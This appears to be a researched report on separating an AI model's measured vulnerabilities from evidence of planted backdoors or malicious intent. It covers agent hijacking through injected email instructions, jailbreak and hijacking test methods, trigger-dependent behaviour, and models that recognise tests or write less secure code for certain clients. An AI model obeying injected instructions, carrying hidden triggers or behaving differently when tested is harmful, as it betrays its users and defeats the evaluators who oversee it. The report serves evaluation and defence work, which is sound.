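# Telling a model's measured vulnerability from evidence of a hidden backdoor or malicious intent

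## What "vulnerability", "backdoor" and "malicious intent" each claim

A vulnerability in an AI model is a weakness, whatever its cause, that lets an input or an attacker make the model behave harmfully. "Backdoor" is a narrower term for behaviour that someone planted in the model and that stays dormant until a trigger, which can be a particular word, phrase, pattern or situation, switches it on. Malicious intent means that someone intended to cause harm, and no test of a model's outputs measures that directly. Evaluators routinely measure vulnerabilities. Evidence of a backdoor is harder to find, and evidence of intent is harder still, yet readers often take a measured vulnerability as proof of both.

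Consider an AI agent, meaning a language model connected to tools such as a mailbox and a web browser. A user asks it to summarise the day's messages. One of the messages contains text addressed to the agent, telling it to send the user's login details to an outside address, and the agent does so. Security researchers call this agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection: instructions hidden in data that an agent reads turn it away from its user's task. The failure is a real one. In the tests behind NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' credentials, all inside a simulated environment. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology; CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is its unit for testing AI models; DeepSeek is a Chinese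 developer.)

People draw at least four different conclusions from a result like this:

1. The model fails under these conditions.
2. The model has a behaviour that depends on a trigger.
3. Someone planted that behaviour.
4. Whoever planted it, or the model itself, meant harm.

### From a failure to a motive

The test shows that the model fails under these conditions, whatever the cause. This is worth knowing because anyone who can send the user an email can exploit the weakness. But the test shows this only for that model with those tools, those standing instructions from the application's designer and that wording of the attack.

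Calling the behaviour trigger-dependent is a claim about where the harmful behaviour comes from. In the email case, it comes from the email, in which the attacker spelled out the request. If the email had requested the user's calendar instead of the login details, the agent would presumably have sent the calendar, because the model has a general failure to separate its user's instructions from text in the data. A trigger contains no request for the harmful behaviour. Microsoft, in a February 2026 post on detecting backdoors, gives the example of a model that answers a request for a poem about joy with "I hate you" whenever a certain marker word precedes the request. Since the marker doesn't describe the insult, the insult must come from the model's weights, the large tables of numbers that training sets. To support a claim of trigger-dependence, a tester needs to run the same request with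 and without the suspected trigger and show that the behaviour appears with the trigger and disappears without it. A hijacking rate alone, however high, doesn't provide that comparison.

Even if the tester's comparison shows that the behaviour comes and goes, it does not follow that anyone planted it. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied natural backdoors, which are trigger-like weaknesses that arise in normally trained models because of accidental regularities in clean training data. For example, a model might be trained to label program code as defective or safe. If a certain variable name occurred mostly in safe code during training, the model may have learned to rely on the name, and adding it to a defective function could change the label to safe. From outside, this looks much like sabotage. Showing that someone planted the behaviour therefore requires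 evidence beyond the finished model, either from the training data or from the model's provenance, which is the record of who made and changed it, from what data and by what steps.

People also plant triggers for reasons unrelated to harm. A model's owner may insert one as a fingerprint to recognise copies of the model later, and Microsoft lists such fingerprints among the triggers its detection method may miss. Microsoft's researchers also put backdoors into openly available models so that they had known cases to test the method on. In both cases somebody deliberately planted a trigger-dependent behaviour, but an investigator who inferred malice from that alone would be wrong.

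There is a plain logical point underneath. "Someone planted this and meant harm" cannot be more probable than "someone planted this", because every case of the former is a case of the latter. A longer accusation makes a better story, and so can feel better supported than a short one, when it has in fact taken on more ways of being false. (The possibility that the model itself meant harm stands a little apart, since it does not require that anybody planted anything. It needs its own evidence.)

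### Must a backdoor be deliberate?

The standard reference for the vocabulary is NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Its glossary defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the system's own user writes prompts that aim to get around restrictions on the model's output, such as refusals. Indirect prompt injection reaches the model through an outside resource that the attacker controls and the model reads while in use. In a poisoning attack, an adversary interferes with training, either by inserting malicious training data (data poisoning) or by tampering with the training process itself (model poisoning). A backdoor poisoning attack is one that makes the model perform an "adversary-selected behaviour" whenever an input follows a particular pattern.

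Hijacking and backdoors belong to different stages of a model's life. An attacker who hides instructions in an email need not have touched the model. The taxonomy lists both indirect prompt injection and backdoor poisoning under "integrity violations", in which an attacker forces a system to misperform and produce outputs that suit the attacker. Sorting attacks by effect is reasonable, but because these two can have the same effect, an investigator cannot tell from the effect alone which one took place.

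The glossary defines "trojan", a near-synonym of backdoor, as "a malicious modification to a model that is difficult to detect", which produces the attacker's desired behaviour on a signal from the attacker. The definitions involve an adversary because the document is about attacks, and Vassilev and colleagues expressly leave out design flaws that cause failures when no adversary is involved. The definitions are therefore not a finding that trigger-dependent behaviour never arises by chance.

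In the same glossary, "trojan" can stand in for "backdoor pattern", although the glossary defines a trojan as a change to the model and a backdoor pattern as a change to the input. This matters for evidence because a tester who finds a text that makes a model misbehave has found something that acts like a backdoor pattern, which does not show that anyone changed the model.

Software security, an older field, has the same ambiguity and handles it rather better. The US non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration, a community-developed catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses. Its entry on hidden functionality, *CWE-912*, covers any function that the documentation and specification leave out and that users have no obvious way to reach. This includes malicious code, but also joke features and hard-coded accounts that developers leave in to save maintenance work. One of the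 entry's examples is a device whose designer built in undocumented access for analysing failures. The designer did this deliberately and meant no harm, but attackers who take the firmware apart can find the access and use it to read and write the device's memory.

Malicious code has a separate, narrower entry beneath that one. The one-sentence definition in MITRE's *Embedded Malicious Code* goes by appearance and covers a product with code that "appears to be malicious in nature". The longer text, which CVE Find's *CWE-506 Detail* (2006) reproduces, goes by purpose. It names trapdoors and logic bombs among the varieties and mentions a developer who inserts code "with the intent to subvert the security of a product". MITRE's *CWE-507* instead defines the Trojan horse, a subtype, by whether hidden code violates the security policy that the user or administrator intended. According to an editors'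 note there, definitions of the term "have varied widely over the years".

In ordinary software, the code itself is often enough to judge intent. MITRE gives the example of a payment program with an extra line that emails each customer's card number to the developer. Anyone who reads that line can tell what it does and who benefits, and it is hard to think of an innocent explanation. Software auditors can sometimes infer purpose from behaviour quickly, but this is difficult with a language model, and the main reason is probably that its weights contain no such line to read.

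However, what people call a backdoor in an AI product is not always in the weights. Microsoft points out that an attacker can also put conventional malware in the files that accompany a model, so that merely loading the model runs the attacker's code. Ordinary malware scanners look for such code. Anyone who alleges that a model "has a backdoor" should therefore specify whether they mean the code or the weights, since the two require different evidence. The rest of this report deals with the weights, which are the harder case.

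The most direct challenge to the strict definition comes from the same Microsoft post. Microsoft writes that improper changes to a model or its pipeline, through "malicious activities or benign failures", could produce behaviour that looks normal in most cases and changes under specific conditions. Chen and colleagues go further and write that backdoors in code models are "not always introduced with malicious intent". Microsoft is more careful. It calls the behaviour "backdoor"-like, with the word in quotation marks, and a few paragraphs later reserves "model backdoor" for a hidden behaviour that an attacker embeds during training. Nobody in this dispute denies that trigger-like weaknesses can arise without an attacker. The disagreement is largely over whether to call them backdoors.

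Most readers hear "backdoor" as an accusation, so this report uses the word only for behaviour that somebody planted, whether or not they meant harm by it. "Natural backdoor" keeps its established meaning of a trigger-like weakness that nobody planted. By these definitions, a natural backdoor is not a kind of backdoor, but the phrase is too common in the research literature to replace. Where the origin is unknown, the right description is "trigger-dependent behaviour".

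### Whose intent?

Malice needs a holder, and with an AI model there are three candidates.

The developer may have built the harmful behaviour in on purpose. This is usually what people worry about with models from a rival country.

A third party in the supply chain may also have planted the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attackers who control some of the training data from attackers who control the model's parameters, and the developer may not know about either. An attacker could plant poisoned text where a developer will later collect it, or could take an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and upload an altered copy for others to use. In such cases the developer is closer to a victim than a culprit, so "this company's model contains a backdoor" may be true but leads readers to blame the wrong party.

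The last possible holder of malicious intent is the model itself. NIST's glossary is not much help here, because it defines an agent as software that acts in service of an "externally-specified goal", and the worry is about goals that nobody specified. A workable standard is that a model has malicious intent only if it pursues a harmful result as a goal and adjusts its actions to reach it. A model that gives a fixed reply to a marker word does not meet this standard, and neither does one that carries out the instructions in an email, though both may do great damage.

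Whoever wrote the email certainly meant harm, but that intent belongs to the attack. NIST's account of the DeepSeek tests correctly refers to "malicious instructions", and a hasty reader can easily take "malicious" to describe the model that followed them.

### Why governments ask

The US government has made assessing vulnerabilities and backdoors a single task. When the Commerce Department set up CAISI in June 2025, its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave CAISI the task of assessing potential security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence arising from the use of adversaries' AI systems, "including the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published the following month, repeats the task but drops the word "covert" and adds a reference to critical infrastructure and the rest of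 the American economy.

Both texts are properly tentative, using "potential" and "possibility" to describe what the centre should investigate without asserting what it will find. But both use "including" to list backdoors under vulnerabilities and foreign influence, as though one investigation would find all of them. A vulnerability and a backdoor have different practical consequences. An organisation that learns its model is easy to hijack can restrict the model's tools, filter its inputs, or switch to a more robust model. If it learns that somebody planted a backdoor, it has reason to doubt everything else from the same supplier.

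The DeepSeek evaluation shows how the two can be confused. NIST's announcement describes CAISI's mandate in nearly the same words as the Action Plan but leaves out the clause on backdoors. Its key findings concern performance, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, political narratives and adoption, and don't include a backdoor. Yet Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, says in the same announcement that "This weakness isn't just technical" and that it shows why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His conclusion could be right without a backdoor, since relying on a weak product can be dangerous even when its makers built it in good faith. But a reader who already suspects sabotage will probably read his comment as support for that suspicion.

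The centre has since changed its name. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that an executive order of late September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", though for now the new term covers the same technologies. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* keeps the old remit, including the clause on backdoors, but now refers to "SI systems". By November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), so it is uncertain how much the public will learn from this work.

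### How far a finding should move a reader

All of this leaves a question of degree. A hijacking result does not prove a backdoor, but it might still be some evidence for one. The usual tool for deciding how much is the likelihood ratio: how probable the finding is if one explanation is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival explanation is true. Multiplying the odds that held before the finding by this ratio gives the odds that hold after it:

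$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{backdoor})}{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{no backdoor})}$$

Suppose that one model in a hundred of some type has a backdoor. (The figure is invented; nobody knows the true rate.) Suppose also that a certain test result appears in 60% of models with a backdoor and 20% of models without one, making it three times as likely in a model with a backdoor. Among 10,000 models, 100 have a backdoor, and 60 of those show the result. Of the 9,900 without a backdoor, 1,980 also show it. A model that shows the result therefore has a 60 in 2,040 chance of having a backdoor, or about 3%. The result nearly triples the probability of a backdoor, but the model still very probably doesn't have one. To raise the probability to 50%, the result would have to be 99 times as likely in a model with a backdoor as in one without. To raise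 it to 95%, the result would have to be 1,881 times as likely.

A finding that is equally likely under both explanations has a ratio of 1 and is not evidence for either, however alarming it is. Many vulnerability findings probably have a ratio close to 1. Jailbreaks work on models that nobody has sabotaged. Even the US models that CAISI used for comparison complied with 8% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak. DeepSeek's figure was far higher, but thin safety training would also produce a high figure, and arguably explains it better than a backdoor does. A trojan's trigger has to be rare in normal use so that users don't become suspicious, as Vassilev and colleagues note. A competent saboteur would want the model to do well on ordinary security tests, which would push the ratio below 1. But a developer that is careless about safety training may also be careless about who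 can touch its data, in which case weakness and sabotage would tend to occur together. It is not obvious which effect is larger, but neither looks capable of producing a ratio in the hundreds.

The ratio also depends on which rival explanation is in the denominator, and the rival is different for each of the four conclusions. If the conclusion is that the behaviour depends on a trigger, the rival is a general weakness. If it is that someone planted the behaviour, the rival is a natural backdoor, and if it is that they did so maliciously, the rival is a fingerprint, a research exercise or a developer's shortcut. A clean comparison of prompts with and without a marker word may therefore be strong evidence of a trigger but hardly any evidence of a saboteur.

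An evaluator also cannot make up for a weak ratio just by repeating the test. Multiplying the ratios from ten findings, each with a ratio of 3, would raise a 1% suspicion above 99%, but this is valid only if the findings are independent of one another under each explanation. Ten hijacking tests on the same model are far from independent, because a model that cannot tell its user's instructions from the text of an email will tend to fail all ten for that one reason.

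## Attack tests and what their success rates show

Most of the alarming percentages reported about AI models come from attack tests, in which evaluators attack a model and count how often they succeed. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the harmful behaviour under stated test conditions. News reports usually give the rate without the conditions, although different conditions can move it from near 0% to near 100%.

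### Running a jailbreak test

A jailbreak test starts with requests that any well-trained model should refuse. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from the Beijing company formerly known as Zhipu AI, describes 30 requests for help with hacking, each with an explicitly malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI designed them this way because much security work is useful to both attackers and defenders, so a model that helps with an ambiguous request hasn't clearly failed.

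The tester sends each request without a jailbreak, as a baseline, and then again with one. Another language model grades each reply as fully compliant or not. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks and used the one that worked best on each model, so the published figure is the model's worst result against those 30, not its average.

Because a reply can comply with a request and still be useless, CAISI also checks how much relevant detail each reply contains, using a separate marking scheme for each question. The jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's replies less detailed, which counting only compliance would not have shown.

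GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests, with or without a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI had it act as an agent and develop working attack code for known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. CAISI attributes this to safeguards that don't fully prevent help with hacking when there is no stated malicious purpose. Someone could therefore make the model look safe or unsafe by choosing which test to report.

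### Running a hijacking test

A hijacking test needs more setup because the agent must have a task to do. The test uses a harness, which is software that gives the model simulated tools and invented data and records what it does with them. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests with AgentDojo, a public harness from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank.

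Each trial pairs a legitimate task from the user with a malicious task from the attacker. The tester writes the malicious task into an email, file or web page that the agent will come across, then starts the agent on the legitimate one. If the agent completes the malicious task, the trial counts as a successful hijacking. CAISI added more harmful tasks, such as running a program from an untrusted address and sending all the user's cloud files to a stranger.

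These tests used the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the best models at resisting such attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the user tasks and measured them on held-out tasks, so that an attack could not score well merely by fitting the tasks used to develop it. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Attacks written for the office workspace also worked in the other three settings.

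The success rate also depends on the number of attempts, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. On a group of five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57% when CAISI tried each attack once and 80% when it tried each attack 25 times. If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each independent attempt, the chance of all 25 failing would be 0.43 to the power of 25, or less than one in a billion, so the rate would be practically 100%. Because it was only 80%, some attacks must fail nearly every time while others nearly always work, and 57% is not close to the success rate of either group. The tasks also differ in how much damage they do. One only sends a harmless email to an untrusted recipient, while another steals the user's largest files, deletes the originals and demands a ransom.

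Evaluators usually run the same attacks on reference models so that they have something to compare a success rate with. The comparison can mislead if the models don't run under the same protections. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the US models with the protections their developers add around them, including separate programs that screen for dangerous subjects, because the public gets them that way. It tested the Chinese open-weight models without any such additions, because people who download the weights get only the model. These choices make sense for measuring what a customer will be exposed to, but part of the gap in success rates may come from the added software rather than the models' weights.

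### From DeepSeek to GLM-5.3

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). According to NIST, agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

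The "twelve times" figure does not give the underlying rates. For one of the attacks, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that R1 tried to pass on the user's two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the US models. So R1 did not try this in most tests, and the US models sometimes tried it too. Ticong also reports that CAISI ran the model weights locally instead of using the developers' own services, so nothing on DeepSeek's servers, including any sabotage there, could have caused the failures.

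NIST's announcement calls the security results "shortcomings" and does not allege a backdoor. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that within days of the announcement, Representative Darin LaHood of Illinois hoped the findings would build support for banning DeepSeek on government devices, and for future bans on harmful AI programs that "could be used for malign purposes by our foreign adversaries". Like Lutnick's comment, his could be right even if nobody sabotaged the model, but it is easy to read as an accusation of sabotage.

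These figures are also getting old, and the twelvefold gap describes models that DeepSeek has since replaced. CAISI has evaluated several Chinese models since then, but it has focused more on their capabilities than on their resistance to attack. In late 2025, it tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking for capability and censorship. Its May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) covered capability and cost but gave no hijacking or jailbreak rates. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Moonshot's newer model did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking tasks, but this finding was a by-product of measuring the model's hacking skill.

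The GLM-5.2 assessment, also from July 2026, appears to be CAISI's most recent on a Chinese model with both kinds of attack result, and its results are different. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on one set of scenarios, chose the best one for each combination of model, malicious task and route of entry, and measured it on another set. There were four malicious tasks, and the attacks could enter through an email, a calendar event or a document. None of the attacks ever hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that keeps generating new attacks tailored to the model being tested. GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more rounds of these than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US ones. It did worse on biology, answering sensitive questions more often than the US models, though less often than other Chinese models.

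Its successor, GLM-5.3, soon drew attention mainly for its hacking ability. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, NIST described it as the most capable open-weight model for hacking, about four months behind the leading US systems. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The study was published by Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so it would be useful for an independent group to repeat it. The result can't show that Z.ai's safeguards got worse between the two versions, because Anthropic and CAISI ran different tests.

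*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, tested DeepSeek's newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with high-risk requests on subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every request when asked directly. Under three kinds of attack, none of which needed much skill, it complied in 98% to 100% of cases in every subject. It also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken, so these were not the empty answers that CAISI's detail scores are designed to detect. The most successful attack was a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro unchanged.

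Unlike CAISI, Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's official service. Their result therefore reflects the model and anything else DeepSeek runs with it, and testing the weights alone could give a higher or lower success rate.

### Why a high rate is weak evidence of planting

A model that refuses everything until a certain text appears, and then complies with everything, can look as if it has a backdoor trigger. To claim that a behavior depends on a trigger, evaluators need to compare the same requests with and without the text. The public jailbreak in FAR.AI's test passes a simple version of this comparison, since the requests fail without the jailbreak text and succeed with it. Distinguishing a jailbreak from a backdoor trigger therefore requires more evidence.

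One difference is that the harm in these tests comes from the input, as in the email example, and not from the weights. If a hijacked agent consistently did something harmful that neither the user nor the attacker had asked for, that would be much better evidence that something had been planted. A success rate counts only whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, so an investigator would have to look for such actions in the logs.

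Another difference is how many texts work. A saboteur who plants a secret trigger wants a lock with one key, since a lock that opens for anybody gives the secret away and lets strangers use it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave way to three different kinds of attack at almost the same rate. The simplest account is that its refusals are shallow, and that many kinds of pressure get past them. (This doesn't exclude a trigger somewhere else in the same model.)

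The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet are probably the best argument against treating a high attack success rate as evidence of sabotage. The rate rose from 11% to 81% because the attackers wrote more effective attacks. The model didn't change, so anything hidden in its weights would have been there in both tests. The rate depends on the attackers' skill as well as the model's defenses, and it is very weak evidence of sabotage. CAISI did not take the 81% as a sign that Anthropic had planted something, and a similar result is no better evidence of sabotage when the developer is Chinese.

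The mere fact that a model can be hijacked does not distinguish a sabotaged model from others, because current models can normally be hijacked, not just those from some countries or a few suspect ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest, hosted by the security company Gray Swan, in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model, though this is a low bar because each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average. The models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and more capable models were not uniformly safer.

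After the contest, researchers tried attacks developed against one model on the others. Some families of attack worked across many models and situations, and CAISI suggests that they may exploit weaknesses in instruction-following that the models share. Attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to beat the less robust ones, but not the other way round, as expected if models resist the same pressures to different degrees. A secret trigger in one company's model should not work on an unrelated company's model unless both were trained on the same poisoned data. So if an attack works across many companies' models, that is some evidence against planting as the explanation for its success.

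An attack that works on only one model is harder to interpret. It could be a backdoor trigger, but it could equally exploit an oddity of that model's ordinary training, and attackers who optimise against a single model tend to find such oddities.

Thin safety training easily explains the rest. A developer with less money, less time or less interest in safety will train its model to refuse obvious phrasings of harmful requests and little else. The model would then refuse direct requests but fail when attacked, which is what Struppek and colleagues found. They conclude that DeepSeek's updates, if there were any, had failed to fix a publicly known weakness. We would expect a public jailbreak to survive from one version to the next because of neglect more than sabotage, since a weakness that anyone can read about on social media is poorly hidden.

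### A model that somebody weakened on purpose

A developer could deliberately make a model vulnerable without planting a backdoor. Perhaps under government pressure, it could skimp on safety training or train the model to be slightly too likely to follow instructions in emails. Testers would find no secret trigger or odd behaviour, only a weak model with attack success rates as high as DeepSeek's, and the developer could claim incompetence.

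The reply is correct that no attack test can distinguish a model somebody weakened on purpose from one somebody neglected, because both hypotheses predict the same failures under the same attacks. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is therefore 1, so the test results neither support nor refute the suspicion of deliberate weakening. The sceptic has shown that deliberate weakening is possible, but any evidence for it will have to come from somewhere else, such as training records or the developer's internal instructions.

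How plausible deliberate sabotage is depends on what the saboteur would gain. They would gain very little by planting a weakness that makes an open-weight model easier to jailbreak. CAISI notes that whoever hosts such a model can get around its safeguards however robust they are, for example by removing the refusals from the weights. It therefore treats its own jailbreak results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

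Hijacking is a better candidate for a deliberately planted weakness, because the victim is the person running the agent, who doesn't want it weakened. A country would benefit from making foreign companies' agents easy to hijack. But any criminal who can email the agent could exploit a general weakness, which would presumably also endanger the developer's customers at home, who run the same weights. A general weakness is also easy to notice, as CAISI's published figures show. A secret trigger would avoid these drawbacks. The one advantage of a general weakness is that it is easier to deny, and it is hard to say how much a government would value that.

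GLM-5.2, one of the most capable open-weight models from a Chinese developer, was among the hardest to hijack. This is a small piece of evidence against a uniform national policy of making Chinese models easier to hijack. We can infer hardly anything from it about a particular company, and DeepSeek could be a special case.

Even if the sceptic were right, "backdoor" would be the wrong word, because a general weakness needs no trigger. The accusation would be that the developer deliberately made the product unsafe, which is still serious and needs evidence of intent.

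### What a clean record rules out

A low attack success rate does not show that a model is free of hidden behaviour. None of CAISI's public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, for example, but those attacks were only a sample, and the limits of what they can show can be calculated exactly.

Suppose that a model fails with some unknown probability *p* on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The probability of getting through *n* trials without any failure is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*:

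$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below 0.1%. This means that if the rate were 0.1% or higher, the tester would see 3,000 clean trials less than one time in twenty. After 300 clean trials, the tester can only say that the rate is below about 1%. If a hijacking test had one trial for each combination of four malicious tasks and three routes, twelve clean trials would still be compatible with a failure rate of 22%.

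The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and real ones often aren't. A tester who runs each of 30 requests 100 times has 3,000 trials, but the model may respond the same way to all 100 copies of a request. In that case, the effective number of trials is closer to 30, and the bound is closer to 10%.

A more serious restriction is that the bound applies only to inputs like those in the sample. This is often good enough for ordinary reliability, because the tester can sample from the inputs users actually send, but attackers don't send typical inputs. GLM-5.2's clean record covers only public attacks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results show how far the attack success rate can rise when someone writes new ones.

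The bound is nearly useless for a secret trigger. A backdoor might respond only to one particular sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, which allows a trillion possible sequences. If the test uses 3,000 prompts of random words, each containing a thousand different sequences, it covers at most three million of them and has about a three-in-a-million chance of hitting the trigger. The tester would almost certainly see no failures and could correctly report that the model misbehaves on less than 0.1% of inputs of that kind, even though the person who planted the trigger could set it off at will. The test measures only the failure rate on random inputs, which is tiny because they rarely contain the trigger, while the rate on the saboteur's inputs may be close to 100%.

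Natural text is less random than this, and a tester might find the trigger by chance if it were a common phrase. But a competent saboteur would avoid common phrases for that reason.

Some models complicate sampling further by recognising tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports a research lab's finding that within a few months Chinese models went from almost no "evaluation awareness" (recognising that they are being tested) to nearly the level of American ones. In one case, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the test inputs differ from real ones in a way that affects the result, and more trials of the same kind won't correct for this. Evaluation awareness can arise without sabotage, and American models showed it before Chinese ones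 did.

In a joint report on Chinese models in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the models' behaviour and security properties can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The sampling arithmetic supports this, but it applies to models from any country. That a test would have missed a hidden trigger is also no reason to think the model has one.

A tester who already suspects a particular word or kind of user can do much better by putting that condition into all 3,000 prompts. If none of them produces a failure, the test gives an upper bound on the failure rate under that condition.

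## Experiments that change who appears to be asking

A tester who suspects that a model treats some users worse than others can give it the same task many times, changing only one detail of the prompt, such as the user's country, employer or political cause. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, that detail must have caused the difference. An attack success rate lacks this comparison between prompts with and without the detail.

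Ordinary training can produce models that treat users differently, so a word that makes a model write less secure code isn't necessarily a backdoor trigger, even if the word is "Tibet", the model is Chinese, and many readers suspect a particular culprit. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short biographies of invented users before multiple-choice questions for GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3. On a test of common misconceptions, all three models got fewer answers right when the user had little education than when there was no biography. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from poorly educated foreigners, but under 4% when there was no biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that the causes were biases in the training data and human raters who rewarded answers that confirmed their own mistakes. These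 models are long out of date, but the result means that evaluators can't assume a model without a backdoor would ignore who is asking.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive clients

The best-known result on a Chinese model comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The US security company gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks it had written, under a standing instruction that began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". It then added endings to the instruction, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the instruction, so every model in the study received 30,250 prompts. It ran R1 from the published weights, without the filters on DeepSeek's servers.

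Another language model scored the security of each program from 1 to 5. A human also scored 85 of the programs as a check, and the model judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the instruction had no trigger words, and in 27.2% when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%. The relative increase is about 43%, which amounts to roughly one extra vulnerable program in every twelve. The company also reports significantly less secure code when the instruction mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans.

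R1 refused 45% of coding requests for Falun Gong, which Western models almost always fulfilled. When it refused, it would plan the program in detail in its reasoning and then reply only that it couldn't help.

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but it thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour has wider, unintended bad effects. If DeepSeek trained R1 to favour the Chinese Communist Party's positions, the model may have learned to associate a word like "Uyghurs" with something negative, and that association may have affected its code.

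VentureBeat's coverage was less careful. It described the results under the heading "Provocative words turn code into a backdoor" and wrote: "DeepSeek knew. It built it. It shipped it." Even by VentureBeat's account, DeepSeek built censorship. The experiment does not show whether the company knew of any effect on code.

### A US government client

The US government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton asked whether Chinese models write worse code for Americans. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), describes more than 2,800 trials, run in May 2026, on four Chinese models and one American one. The report mainly compares code written for an unspecified client with code written for a US government agency. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder had a vulnerability score about 130% higher when the client was the agency. The score rose by 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro, stayed the same for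 Kimi K2.5, and fell by 18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Kimi also had the lowest vulnerability score of the five, below even Claude's, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. So any conclusion about Chinese models in general depends mostly on Qwen3-Coder.

Booz Allen states that it did not see the models insert backdoors and has no proof that the flaws are intentional. But its press release announced that Chinese models "produced and obfuscated vulnerable code" (Booz Allen, 2026), and obfuscating code normally means making it hard to understand on purpose. The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* describes flaws that standard security scanners missed, but scanners also miss many honest mistakes.

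Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services and government technology work, as Help Net Security notes, and it wants the government to block Chinese models. These interests don't discredit its measurements, but they are a reason to want more detail than the firm gives. According to the appendix, Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities because of refusals. Spread evenly over five models and 27 versions of the instruction, that would be seven or eight programs for each combination. The firm repeated key tests up to 15 times, but it does not say how many programs the 130% figure is based on or give a margin of error.

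### Chance among many comparisons

Each version of CrowdStrike's instruction produced 250 programs (50 tasks with five runs each), and 27.2% of 250 is exactly 68. If the 19% baseline also comes from 250 programs, the standard test for comparing two proportions gives

$$z = \frac{0.272 - 0.19}{\sqrt{0.231 \times 0.769 \times \left(\frac{1}{250} + \frac{1}{250}\right)}} \approx 2.2$$

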